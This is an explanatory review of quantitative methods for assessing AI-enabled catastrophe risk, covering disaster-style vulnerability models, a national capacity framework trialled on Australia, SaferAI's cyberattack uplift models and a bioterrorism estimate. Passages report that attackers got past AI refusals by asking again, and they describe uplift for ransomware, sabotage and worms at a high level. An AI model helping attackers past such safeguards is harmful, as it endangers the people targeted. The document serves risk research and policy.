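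The overlap can make a calculation wrong. Region B's death rate of 0.4% already reflects its ambulances and hospital generators, so dividing the risk by a score for "capacity" would count them twice. Defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur without any emergency response avoids this. If 1% of the population would die without a response, and the response prevents 60% of those deaths, the death rate is again 0.4%. But nobody has observed a modern region go through a disaster with no response at all, so the 1% would be largely guesswork.

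Cooke also describes the "pressure and release" model, which traces vulnerability back to its causes. A shortage of generator fuel at hospitals, for example, is an unsafe condition. It may result from pressures such as budget cuts, which may in turn result from older root causes, such as a political system in which the region has little influence. The model is useful for deciding what to reform, but researchers developed it for natural disasters, and it doesn't explain how an attacker selects a target.

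### Applying the model to AI

AI researchers have mostly used the model to sort risks and safety measures, and rarely to calculate anything. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give an early example in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. They present the same three-factor equation but call it "notional". In their version, hazard means how severe and widespread the source of danger is, the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact, and the analyst brings in the probabilities afterwards.

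They then use the factors to classify AI safety research. Work on robustness reduces vulnerability, because it helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring reduces exposure by detecting misuse or hidden behaviour early. Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems safe goals, reduces the hazard. Systemic safety, which covers problems in society such as poor collective judgement, can reduce all three factors. This classification shows a funder that the areas complement each other, but not which would save more lives.

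Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a version that divides by the "ability to cope". They argue that people may have no ability to cope once they have lost control of a powerful AI system, which makes the risk limitless. But the risk is limitless here because the formula divides by zero. With UNDRO's units, vulnerability can't exceed 1, so even the worst event kills no more people than were exposed. An analyst who thinks extinction is worse than its death toll suggests, because it also prevents future generations from existing, should add that loss explicitly.

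*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) compares AI systems that are risky for different reasons. For a system that diagnoses skin cancer, the main concern is the hazard, since one error can be fatal. A recommender system on a social network does much less harm to each person, but it reaches almost every user of the platform, so exposure is very high. Social robots in care homes or in classes for autistic children reach few people and seldom injure anyone, but their users are unusually vulnerable. Zanotti and colleagues break risk into these parts to show where people can intervene, not to propose a new definition of risk.

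This helps with general-purpose models, whose developers cannot list every hazard in advance but can still limit how many people a hazard could affect, for instance by giving a new language model to a small group first. An analyst could represent the type of release as a multiplier on exposure. Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that a small trial may miss risks that appear only when millions of people use a system, and that a larger trial puts more people at risk. They therefore recommend continuous monitoring after release. Limiting the number of users works better for accidents than for attacks. In the power-cut example, a single criminal group with access to the model could expose a million people who have never used it.

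In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to the EU's AI Act, which assigns AI systems to four risk categories mainly according to their area of use. They argue that the same system can be more or less dangerous depending on the circumstances, so regulators should assess concrete scenarios. They adapt a model from climate research with four determinants: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Each determinant has "drivers", which may add up, make one another worse or set off further drivers. For software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the hazards include poor training data and opaque calculations. Both defendants and legal principles such as equality are exposed. Vulnerability increases with poverty or when judges don't understand the data, while data standards and human oversight are part of the response. *Foundations for Risk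 Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the same determinants and a similar court example.

In the scenario method, hazard and response determine the likelihood, while hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine the severity. A grid then converts likelihood and severity into one of the Act's four categories. Novelli and colleagues do not give a rule for turning, say, poor training data and strong oversight into a likelihood, so the assessor has to judge. The grid is also a poor fit for catastrophes. Its lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20%, and even the most severe harm in that band counts as "limited" risk. The attack on Region B, with a 2% yearly chance of 4,000 deaths, would therefore fall into the same category as ordinary chatbots.

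The second stage tests whether the category is proportionate, using a formula from legal theory:

weight = (interference × importance of the principle that the system serves) ÷ (concrete importance of protecting the competing principle × its general importance)

"Interference" is how much the legal restrictions obstruct the system's purpose. In the court example, the software serves public safety, and the competing principle is that courts should punish people only for their own guilt. Banning the software scores 16 for interference and everything else scores 4, so the weight is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4. Novelli and colleagues accept weights from 1 to 4, so they conclude that the ban is appropriate. If the general importance of the competing principle were 2, the weight would be 8 and they would reconsider the category. But they also say that a weight above 1 means the principle served by the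 system prevails, so it is not clear why a weight of 4 should support a ban. They concede that nobody can set binding numbers for fundamental rights in advance, but defend the formula as a way to make the balancing explicit.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for measuring the conditions outside the AI system. The framework is meant to supplement AI developers' tests of a model with information about the countries where people will use it, and to show governments where they are badly prepared. It divides a country's condition into three parts. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make the country more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity is its ability to absorb a shock, respond and recover in the immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity consists of policies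 that reduce the risk over the medium and long term.

An assessor cannot measure any of these directly and instead chooses observable facts, called indicators, to stand in for them. The prototype covers two types of attack, and its indicators include the following.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Use of the internet and online banking; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds; infant mortality; population density and mass gatherings; extremist groups; available weapons materials, equipment and expertise |
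| Coping capacity | Incident tracking and response; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install software fixes | Emergency plans and services; surveillance and reporting; medical stockpiles; trained responders and specialists |
| Adaptive capacity | Future supply of security staff; security standards; protection of critical infrastructure; AI tools for defence | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term planning; public preparedness; AI-based early warning |

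National income, the state's ability to govern, and democracy and peace are indicators of vulnerability to both types of attack. An assessor could fill in the indicators using statistics, questionnaires to officials or outside experts, or both. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI, but thought researchers had not yet defined it well enough for this purpose.

The list does not separate the factors of the original equation. It has no category for exposure, although internet use largely measures it. It puts the number of cyberattacks and the presence of extremist groups under vulnerability, but these are evidence about the hazard. An analyst who multiplied such a vulnerability score by the probability of an attack would count the attackers twice. Saeri and colleagues' expert ratings also mixed exposure into vulnerability. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment*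 (2023), a survey of assessment frameworks, treats vulnerability as a property of the AI system and its related components.

Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur without a meaningful response from society, which would have kept it separate from coping capacity. They decided that this definition was analytically precise but too difficult to measure.

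### What the Australian trial found

Gandhi and colleagues tried their prototype on Australia, using public data. They chose Australia because they knew its AI policies and expected the data to be available. Much of the comparison relied on the Global Health Security Index, a 2021 ranking of countries' preparedness for outbreaks, and on averages for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
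|---|---|---|
| Healthcare capacity, index score | 72.2% | 5th in the world |
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 3.2 | OECD average 4.0 |
| Medical supply chain, index score | 61.1% | 15th in the world |
| Businesses with 10 or more employees that had cyberattacks | 30.5% | OECD average 19.5% |
| Government bodies that met cybersecurity requirements in 2024 | 15% | None given |

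They concluded that Australia may have room for improvement in four areas:

- medical stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies;
- checks on purchases of chemical and biological materials, and training for such attacks;
- cybersecurity practices across government;
- its cybersecurity workforce, and especially the share of organisations that meet the core requirements.

Officials could start to fix some vulnerabilities without waiting for a complete theory of AI risk. Australia, for example, did not require sellers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. Its armed forces' health command had not run a chemical and biological health course since 2012, according to a 2019 article. Only two of six hospitals in a Queensland survey had trained for such an attack in the previous year.

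The trial could not show whether Australia is prepared enough, because Gandhi and colleagues had not defined adequate resilience or collected the same data for other countries. They therefore gave no overall score. They also had no estimate of how likely the attacks were or how much damage they would do, so the results cannot replace the 0.05% or 0.4% in the two-region example.

How vulnerable a country appears also depends on the indicator chosen. Australia's healthcare capacity looks excellent in the index, but its number of hospital beds is little more than half the OECD average. On cybersecurity, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in its top tier, while 85% of Australian government bodies failed to meet the required practices. A high ranking can also mislead when most countries score poorly. Australia ranked second for biological research safeguards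 with a score of only 50%.

Some of the substitutes are weak. Gandhi and colleagues used Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, as a stand-in for its cybersecurity professionals, although most programmers do not work in security. One entry for the national response plan is a grade of B− against a NATO standard, given by "CLAUDE", apparently Anthropic's language model. Gandhi and colleagues also found no cybersecurity index with useful detail, and much of the information was out of date. They describe the indicators as only indicative and the framework as a preliminary input to a wider assessment.

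Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such results to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in each country. This makes sense for harms that stay where the user is, but it is risky for cyberattacks, because a criminal in a well-defended country can attack a poorly defended one. If a developer relaxed the safeguards in Region A because its hospitals are well prepared, criminals there could use the model to harm people in Region B.

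### When attackers choose their targets

By multiplying its terms, the disaster equation treats the hazard as independent of vulnerability. This is reasonable for earthquakes, since weak buildings do not make an earthquake more likely. Attackers, however, can look for weak targets. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a "threat" as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, but their equation has no term for how that intent changes the probabilities.

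Suppose the criminals learn that Region B is more vulnerable, and the yearly chance of an attack rises to 3% there and falls to 1% in Region A. The average is still 2%, but expected deaths across both regions rise from 120 to 140 a year. Region B then buys generators and batteries, which lower its death rate in an attack from 0.4% to 0.1%. If the attack probabilities stayed the same, total expected deaths would fall to 50 a year. But if the criminals now prefer Region A and the probabilities swap, the total falls only to 70, with 60 in Region A and 10 in Region B. Region B's purchases still prevent 70 expected deaths a year overall, 20 fewer than if the probabilities had stayed the same, but expected deaths in Region A rise from 20 to 60.

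Attackers don't always prefer the most vulnerable targets. Terrorists who want many deaths might choose Region B, while extortionists might choose Region A because its companies can pay a larger ransom. An analyst therefore needs to know who the attackers are and what they want before deciding how the factors are correlated.

An analyst can reasonably answer this objection with a more flexible model. Cooke suggests writing risk as a general function of its factors instead of their product, and Novelli and colleagues include interactions between hazards and vulnerabilities. An analyst can also build a separate scenario for each type of attacker and estimate how each would react to new defences. These changes preserve the idea that damage depends on who is exposed and how vulnerable they are, but they make the equation much less simple because someone must specify how strongly attackers respond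 to weakness. Neither work provides such an estimate for AI-assisted attacks.

### AI as hazard, victim and defence

The same AI system can be a hazard, an exposed asset and part of the response, whereas in flood planning the flood and the wall are usually easy to tell apart. The electricity company's AI agent might detect intruders, which makes it part of the response. It is also an exposed asset, because criminals might hack it, and it would be a hazard if it shut down a substation by mistake. Gandhi and colleagues count AI tools for cyber defence towards adaptive capacity, but installing them can also change the other factors.

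Suppose Region B's company installs such an agent, and the yearly chance of a successful attack falls from 2% to 1.2%. The agent also has a 0.3% chance per year of causing a similar power cut by itself. Because the company has reduced its staff, repairs take longer and the death rate rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. Expected deaths fall from 80 a year to 75. An assessment that included only the better defence would have given a figure of 48.

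Analysts usually handle this by assigning the roles separately for each scenario. The agent is the defence in the scenario where criminals attack and the hazard in the one where it makes the mistake. This works if the analyst includes every scenario and adds up the results. It is harder when several companies buy the same agent, because one flaw could then disable all their defences at once. Something similar happened in Australia in July 2024, without any attacker, when a faulty software update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines, police and media and cost more than A$1 billion.

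### Weighting the indicators

An assessor who combines indicators into one score must decide how much weight to give each. In an invented example, one country scores 9 out of 10 for coping capacity and 3 for adaptive capacity, and another scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the first country rates as better prepared, at 6.0 against 5.5. If adaptive capacity counts double, the second rates as better prepared, at about 5.7 against 5.0. Better data about the countries would not settle which weights are right.

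If researchers had many AI-assisted attacks to study, they could check whether countries with large stockpiles suffered fewer deaths than countries with many hospital beds, which might settle how to weight these indicators. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that weighting is especially difficult when data about past shocks are sparse, and that they have not yet established the conceptual and empirical grounds for their choice of indicators.

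One way to avoid the problem is to leave the indicators separate, as the assessment of Australia did. An official who learns that only 15% of government bodies meet the security requirements can see the weakness without a weight, but she needs something like a weight if she can afford either better cybersecurity or larger medical stockpiles, but not both. Records of past power cuts and cyberattacks could supply some of the missing evidence on vulnerability and coping capacity, because a hospital without power faces many of the same problems whether a storm, a software fault or an AI-assisted attack caused the failure. However, these records cannot show how often AI will make such attacks succeed.

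## How can the likely damage from AI-assisted attacks be calculated?

Records of past cyberattacks show roughly how much harm a successful attack does, but not how many more attacks will succeed when criminals use AI. SaferAI, a research organisation, has made one of the first systematic attempts to calculate the difference. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out its method in six steps:

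1. Choose the attack scenarios to model.
2. Split each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who don't use AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose risk indicators, such as benchmark scores, that say something about each quantity.
5. Estimate how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs many thousands of times.

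### Four factors

The quantities in step 2 fit into a short formula:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Here is an invented example, in which criminals extort money from companies.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 23% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 27% |
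| Probability of success | 2% | 4% | 2 | 40% |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $12 million | 1.2 | 10% |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $115.2 million | 5.76 | 100% |

The uplift is $95.2 million a year. No factor more than doubles, but the total rises almost sixfold because the increases multiply one another.

That also makes it awkward to say how much of the rise each factor caused. If only the number of attackers had changed, the yearly damage would have gone up by $10 million. The other three factors, each changed alone, would have added $12 million, $20 million and $4 million. These sum to $46 million, less than half of the actual rise. SaferAI gets round this with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and the logarithm of 5.76 is 1.751, so the doubled probability of success gets 0.693 ÷ 1.751, or 40%, of the credit. (This is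 a version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors.)

The shares show which factor grew most in proportion, but not how much damage a countermeasure would prevent. If companies improved their defences enough to bring the probability of success back to 2%, the yearly damage would halve to $57.6 million. This would remove about 60% of the uplift, even though the probability of success has a share of only 40%.

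The same table gives two other measures that SaferAI uses. "Volume uplift" is the growth in the number of attempts, from 100 to 240 a year, or 2.4-fold. "Efficacy uplift" is the growth in the probability of success, which doubles here. The distinction is useful because arresting attackers reduces volume uplift, while better network security mainly reduces efficacy uplift.

### From scenarios to a baseline

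Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the method to build nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They combined types of attacker, target and attack method, and ranked the attackers on a five-level scale from amateurs to the best state hacking units. They kept combinations that were realistic, different from one another and generally common in the past.

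They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means we can learn little about cyberattacks in general from the number of scenarios that show uplift.

To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divided each attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network, spreading through it and stealing data. They decided against a detailed tree of attack routes through one typical network because no single network could represent thousands of different companies, and the data are too sparse at that level of detail. In their models, the attacker must succeed at every stage, and the estimate for each stage assumes success at the previous one.

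Small gains at each stage of an attack compound. Suppose an attack has four stages with success chances of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, which multiply to 2%. An AI system that raised each chance by about a fifth (from 50% to 59.5%, for instance) would double the overall probability to 4%. An assessor who looked at only one stage might think the help was minor.

Murray and colleagues calculated baseline damage for one scenario, attacks on small companies with ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They assumed 10 criminal groups making 200 attempts each per year, a 6.4% probability of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these figures gives about $102 million a year. An attempt must succeed at every stage, so only about one in 16 succeeds overall, even though several stages had a 90% chance of success and the hardest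 had 50%.

Most of the damage from each successful attack is the cost of recovery, at $650,000. The ransom adds an average of $165,000, because about 30% of victims pay and the assumed average payment is $550,000. Murray and colleagues arrived at $550,000 by scaling up a survey figure of $106,000, using the ratio between mean and median ransom demands in an earlier survey. This guess doesn't matter very much, since using $106,000 instead would reduce the damage per success from $815,000 to about $682,000. An error in the number of groups would matter much more, because the total damage is directly proportional to it.

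The total yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide is uncertain. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the non-profit research group GovAI, treats that total as a missing baseline for AI risk assessment. Without it, nobody can convert an estimate such as "AI increases cybercrime by 10%" into dollars.

### Linking benchmark scores to the inputs

SaferAI wanted risk models that would still work when a new AI system came out, so it tied their inputs to benchmark scores. It reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model grade the answers. It kept Cybench, a set of hacking exercises of the kind used in competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

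Murray and colleagues then matched each uncertain input to one of the two benchmarks. They used BountyBench to estimate the chance of getting into a network, because its tasks include attacks on software that is open to the internet. They used Cybench to estimate the chance of spreading through the network, since a few of its exercises involve several servers. They also used Cybench for the chance that a victim pays, although they acknowledge that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiations. They had no benchmark for deceiving people, which is a serious gap for the scenarios that begin with a fraudulent email.

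SaferAI then ranked the tasks by difficulty. It ranked Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has no such record, so a language model ranked its tasks in four ways and SaferAI combined the results. The estimators then considered what chance of success the attackers would have at a given stage if they had an AI system that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for ransomware against small companies, and a language model playing five expert roles estimated the inputs for the other scenarios.

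Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, which makes it hard to place them on this scale. The best BountyBench result available to SaferAI came from an OpenAI system that had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest out of 47. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. They call the procedure imperfect. One problem is that a system that can exploit a few very difficult flaws may be more useful to a skilled attacker than one that reliably solves easy exercises.

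Experiments with human participants would give more direct evidence. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* compared people who tried hacking challenges with and without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and participants with technical skills 1.4 times faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers also can't test AI systems that don't exist yet, or recruit a hostile government's hackers as participants. Someone would still have to judge how a 2.2-fold speedup would affect the number of attacks per year.

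### Combining the estimates

For each input, every estimator gives a most likely value, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. SaferAI fits a probability curve to each answer. A computer then picks one estimator at random, draws a value for every input from that estimator's curves and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this 100,000 times gives the average yearly damage and the chance that a year's damage exceeds, say, $1 billion.

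Simply multiplying the most likely values would give a misleading answer when the curves are lopsided. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a curve whose mean follows this rule:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert thinks that the damage per success in the extortion example is most likely $12 million, but could be as low as $5 million or as high as $49 million. The mean is (5 + 4 × 12 + 49) ÷ 6, or $17 million. With 9.6 successful attacks a year, the expected damage is $163.2 million, instead of the $115.2 million calculated from the most likely value. The difference comes entirely from the small chance of very expensive attacks.

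The simulation treats an estimator's inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others.

### Results of the nine models

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI available in late 2025 and with an AI that "saturates" the benchmarks, meaning that it can reliably solve all the tasks. With the late-2025 AI, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios.

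| Attackers | Attack | Expected damage with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One amateur | Fraud with altered invoices | Higher, with the largest rise |
| One to three criminals | Theft of data and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Theft and sale of login details | Higher |
| A professional criminal group | Overloading a company's servers | Higher |
| A professional criminal group | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
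| A professional criminal group | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| A leading state-level institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
| A leading state-level institution | Sabotage of a very large electricity company | Higher |
| The top unit of a leading state | Theft of weapons designs | Lower |

The amateur fraudster gained the most because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. This result is plausible, but the models derived it from scores on hacking exercises that involve neither skill.

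The two decreases are less plausible. The simulated experts reasoned that an AI tool might mislead highly skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that the baseline damage from a theft is at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $27 million, so the mean is $6 million. A simulated expert then estimates the damage with AI as $1.5 million, $2.5 million and $6.5 million. The lowest and most likely values have both risen, but the mean has fallen to $3 million because the new range leaves out the very expensive cases. The language model often gave narrow, symmetrical ranges of this kind, which may also have made the increases in other scenarios look too small.

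The uncertainty is very large. These are the simulated experts' figures for ransomware against small companies, for all such attacks in a year:

| AI available to the attackers | Low end (5th percentile) | Most likely | High end (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Saturates both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

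The most likely damage nearly doubles between the two levels of AI, but the ranges overlap almost completely. In the first row, the high end is about 200 times the low end. The $103 million for the AI of late 2025 is not directly comparable to the $102 million baseline, which was calculated by multiplying single estimates rather than by running a simulation, so the small difference does not show that this AI adds nothing. The human experts estimated much larger increases for this scenario, some more than ten times as large.

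No single factor explained the increases. The number of attackers grew most in some scenarios, while the probability of success or the damage grew most in others. Attempts per attacker never contributed most, and the simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract the police and require more equipment. At least one real case suggests that the number of attempts could be important. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, although nobody knows how many he would have attacked without it.

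The models also show where attacks most often fail, which may be more useful to a company than the totals. In the scenario that human experts estimated, attackers without AI had more trouble obtaining administrator rights than spreading to other computers. With the AI of late 2025, spreading was harder than obtaining those rights, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the work. A company that has spent its budget protecting administrator accounts might do better to divide its network into separate parts.

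SaferAI used pairs of scenarios to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets. It found little sign of this for ransomware. For sabotage, the number of attackers grew more for the very large electricity company than for the regional one, but the number of successful attacks grew less. The method works badly for attacks that nobody makes today, because it multiplies a baseline number of attackers that is zero, so the estimate stays at zero however large the increase.

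### Does the "saturated" case describe today's AI?

Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, using a Cybench score of 55% from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a BountyBench score of 12.5% from the OpenAI system. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the "late 2025" results probably understate the damage current systems could do.

The saturated figures may not be right for current systems, because they assume an AI that solves the hardest selected task on each benchmark, and everything easier, at the first attempt. A near-perfect score on Cybench alone would not justify using them, because BountyBench results determine the estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of getting into the network. Before using the saturated figures, an assessor should check a current system's results on both benchmarks, task by task.

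If a system solves every task in both benchmarks, they can't distinguish it from a stronger successor, so the calculated damage stops rising while the real danger may continue to grow. One of SaferAI's criteria was that a benchmark should not be saturated, so these two will be useful only for a limited time. In the discussion under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic doubted that benchmark scores were a good guide to the likely impact of Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and said it was adding evidence from simulated computer networks, records of AI behaviour and reports of real incidents.

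### Safeguards, defences and the largest attacks

SaferAI assumed that all the attackers in a scenario use the AI and that no safeguard stops them. It left safeguards out because determined attackers can currently get past most of them. Safeguards still hinder attackers somewhat. In the RAND experiment, the AI refused a request from half of the participants who had access to it, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If that chance were 25% in the extortion example, the uplift would fall from $95.2 million to $23.8 million.

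The models also assume that companies do not improve their defences. The critic of the forum post thought that such reactions, and the extra attackers drawn in by profitable attacks, could change the result more than any error in the individual estimates. He would rather ask experts directly for the total damage. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, but conceded that relying on static models was probably the biggest drawback of its method.

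It is hard to say whether the results are too high or too low overall. Ignoring safeguards and better defences makes the estimate for each scenario too high. But the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and experts at a workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues thought models with partial coverage may in effect give a lower bound on the total. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

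Most of the nine scenarios also describe ordinary crimes rather than catastrophes. Ransomware against small companies could cost over $1 billion in a year, but that total would come from many attacks that typically cost about $1 million each, so it would not meet California's single-incident test. The sabotage scenarios are more relevant, and in the larger one about a million customers lose power. However, Murray and colleagues count only economic damage, so their results leave out deaths that might follow a long power cut. They also acknowledge that experts find it hard to estimate rare, extreme losses by giving a range around an average.

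GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines a more clearly catastrophic event. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, so one release can damage organisations worldwide. Drawing on past worms, the report similarly breaks the risk down into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. It concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build elite hacking tools, worms that destroy data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage per year.

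GovAI also surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. When respondents assumed that this capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This was a pilot survey from 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and respondents had to imagine the capability. But for a government planning for disasters, the chance of a single $10 billion event is much more useful to know than the yearly cost of ransomware.

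### Modelling the whole system of attack and defence

Jackson and colleagues propose a broader kind of model than SaferAI's, which follows one chain of events per scenario. They want to represent everything that affects whether an AI-assisted threat becomes intolerable, including the defenders' measures. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts connected by arrows from causes to effects. Each fact has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes.

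In this invented example, two causes affect whether a fraudulent email deceives an employee.

| Did AI write the email? | Does the company have a strong filter? | Chance that the email succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 8% |
| Yes | Yes | 2% |
| No | No | 3% |
| No | Yes | 1% |

Suppose that AI writes 60% of these emails, and that half of the AI-written emails and half of the human-written ones go to companies with strong filters. An AI-written email then succeeds 5% of the time on average and a human-written one 2% of the time, so the overall success rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 2%, or 3.8%. If every company installed a strong filter, the rate would fall to 1.6%.

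Investigators can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If an email has succeeded, the probability that AI wrote it is 3% ÷ 3.8%, or 79%, up from 60% before anyone knew the outcome. When investigators learn something new about attacks, filters or AI use, they can update that part of the network and recalculate the rest. A network is therefore a good way to combine benchmark results, tests by hired attackers and incident reports, which otherwise remain in separate documents.

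SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but much simpler ones, designed to calculate the overall probability of success. Murray and colleagues explain that the models cannot calculate, for instance, how likely one stage was to succeed given that another did.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain money or access. They consider how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of victims, the automation of attacks and the number of messages sent, as well as how defenders can use AI against phishing. They do not propose a single definitive threshold for acceptable risk.

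More causes require many more estimates. A table with one row for each combination of causes has four rows for two yes-or-no causes but 1,024 for ten, and most of those combinations lack good data. An analyst can reduce the number of estimates by grouping causes or assuming a simple rule for how they combine, but this makes the analysis somewhat less realistic.

A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop. Calculating the probability of an effect requires the probabilities of its causes, so if two facts each cause the other, the calculation can't start. The network therefore can't directly represent how attackers and defenders react to each other. In the extortion example, losses of $115.2 million might lead companies to improve their security, which would reduce the probability of success from 4% to 3% and the yearly damage to $86.4 million. But the profits might also attract ten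 more attackers, which would bring the damage back up to $115.2 million.

The usual solution is to give each year its own part of the diagram. Losses in 2026 then affect defences in 2027, which affect losses in 2027, and no arrow leads back in time. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible in their later review of both approaches, but warn that it greatly increases the number of estimates needed. Someone would have to estimate how much companies spend after a given loss, how well the spending works and how quickly criminals respond. Another option is to simulate individual attackers and defenders who react to one another, although this needs the same kind of information.

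For now, the choice of model depends on the question. An electricity company that wants to know which stage of an attack to block can use a scenario model like SaferAI's. A regulator who wants to know whether better email filters would cancel out the effect of a new AI system needs a model more like the network, which includes defences.

### Biological attacks

Researchers have also begun to build quantitative models of biological misuse, where the possible harm is far greater and the data are much worse. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model has six inputs:

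- the number of people with each level of scientific training;
- the share of them who could make such a virus;
- the share whom the authorities or other safeguards would stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

He compared the baseline with a hypothetical AI that passes two tests. It would enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and it would help produce attack plans that an expert panel rated "satisfactory". Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed his analysis and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

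| | Baseline | With the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

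If the AI could also help identify dangerous new viruses, Righetti's central estimate would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year. As with the power cut, this average comes from rare disasters, each of which would kill 2.5 million people in his central estimate.

In Righetti's model, the number of people who could carry out an attack grows about elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold. The chance grows less because most of the newly capable people have less training in biology, and he judged that people with less training were less likely to try.

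The reviewers' agreement is encouraging but not independent, because they had read Righetti's analysis before they answered. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline risk, but that limit is loose. If the yearly chance were 1.4%, which is the top of Righetti's range and nearly ten times his central estimate, there would still be about a 49% chance of seeing no such epidemic in 50 years.

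His model also covers only one type of attack. It leaves out attacks by governments and larger groups, as well as diseases such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person. It estimates the effect of a hypothetical AI rather than any released system. SaferAI is now applying its six steps to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which should widen the range of scenarios.

More scenarios won't solve the problem of measuring how much AI helps in a laboratory. The experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that biological data are uncertain, that results vary with place and environment, and that laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to put into words. Those skills determine how many people could make a virus, with or without AI, so they affect both the baseline and the uplift in Righetti's model.

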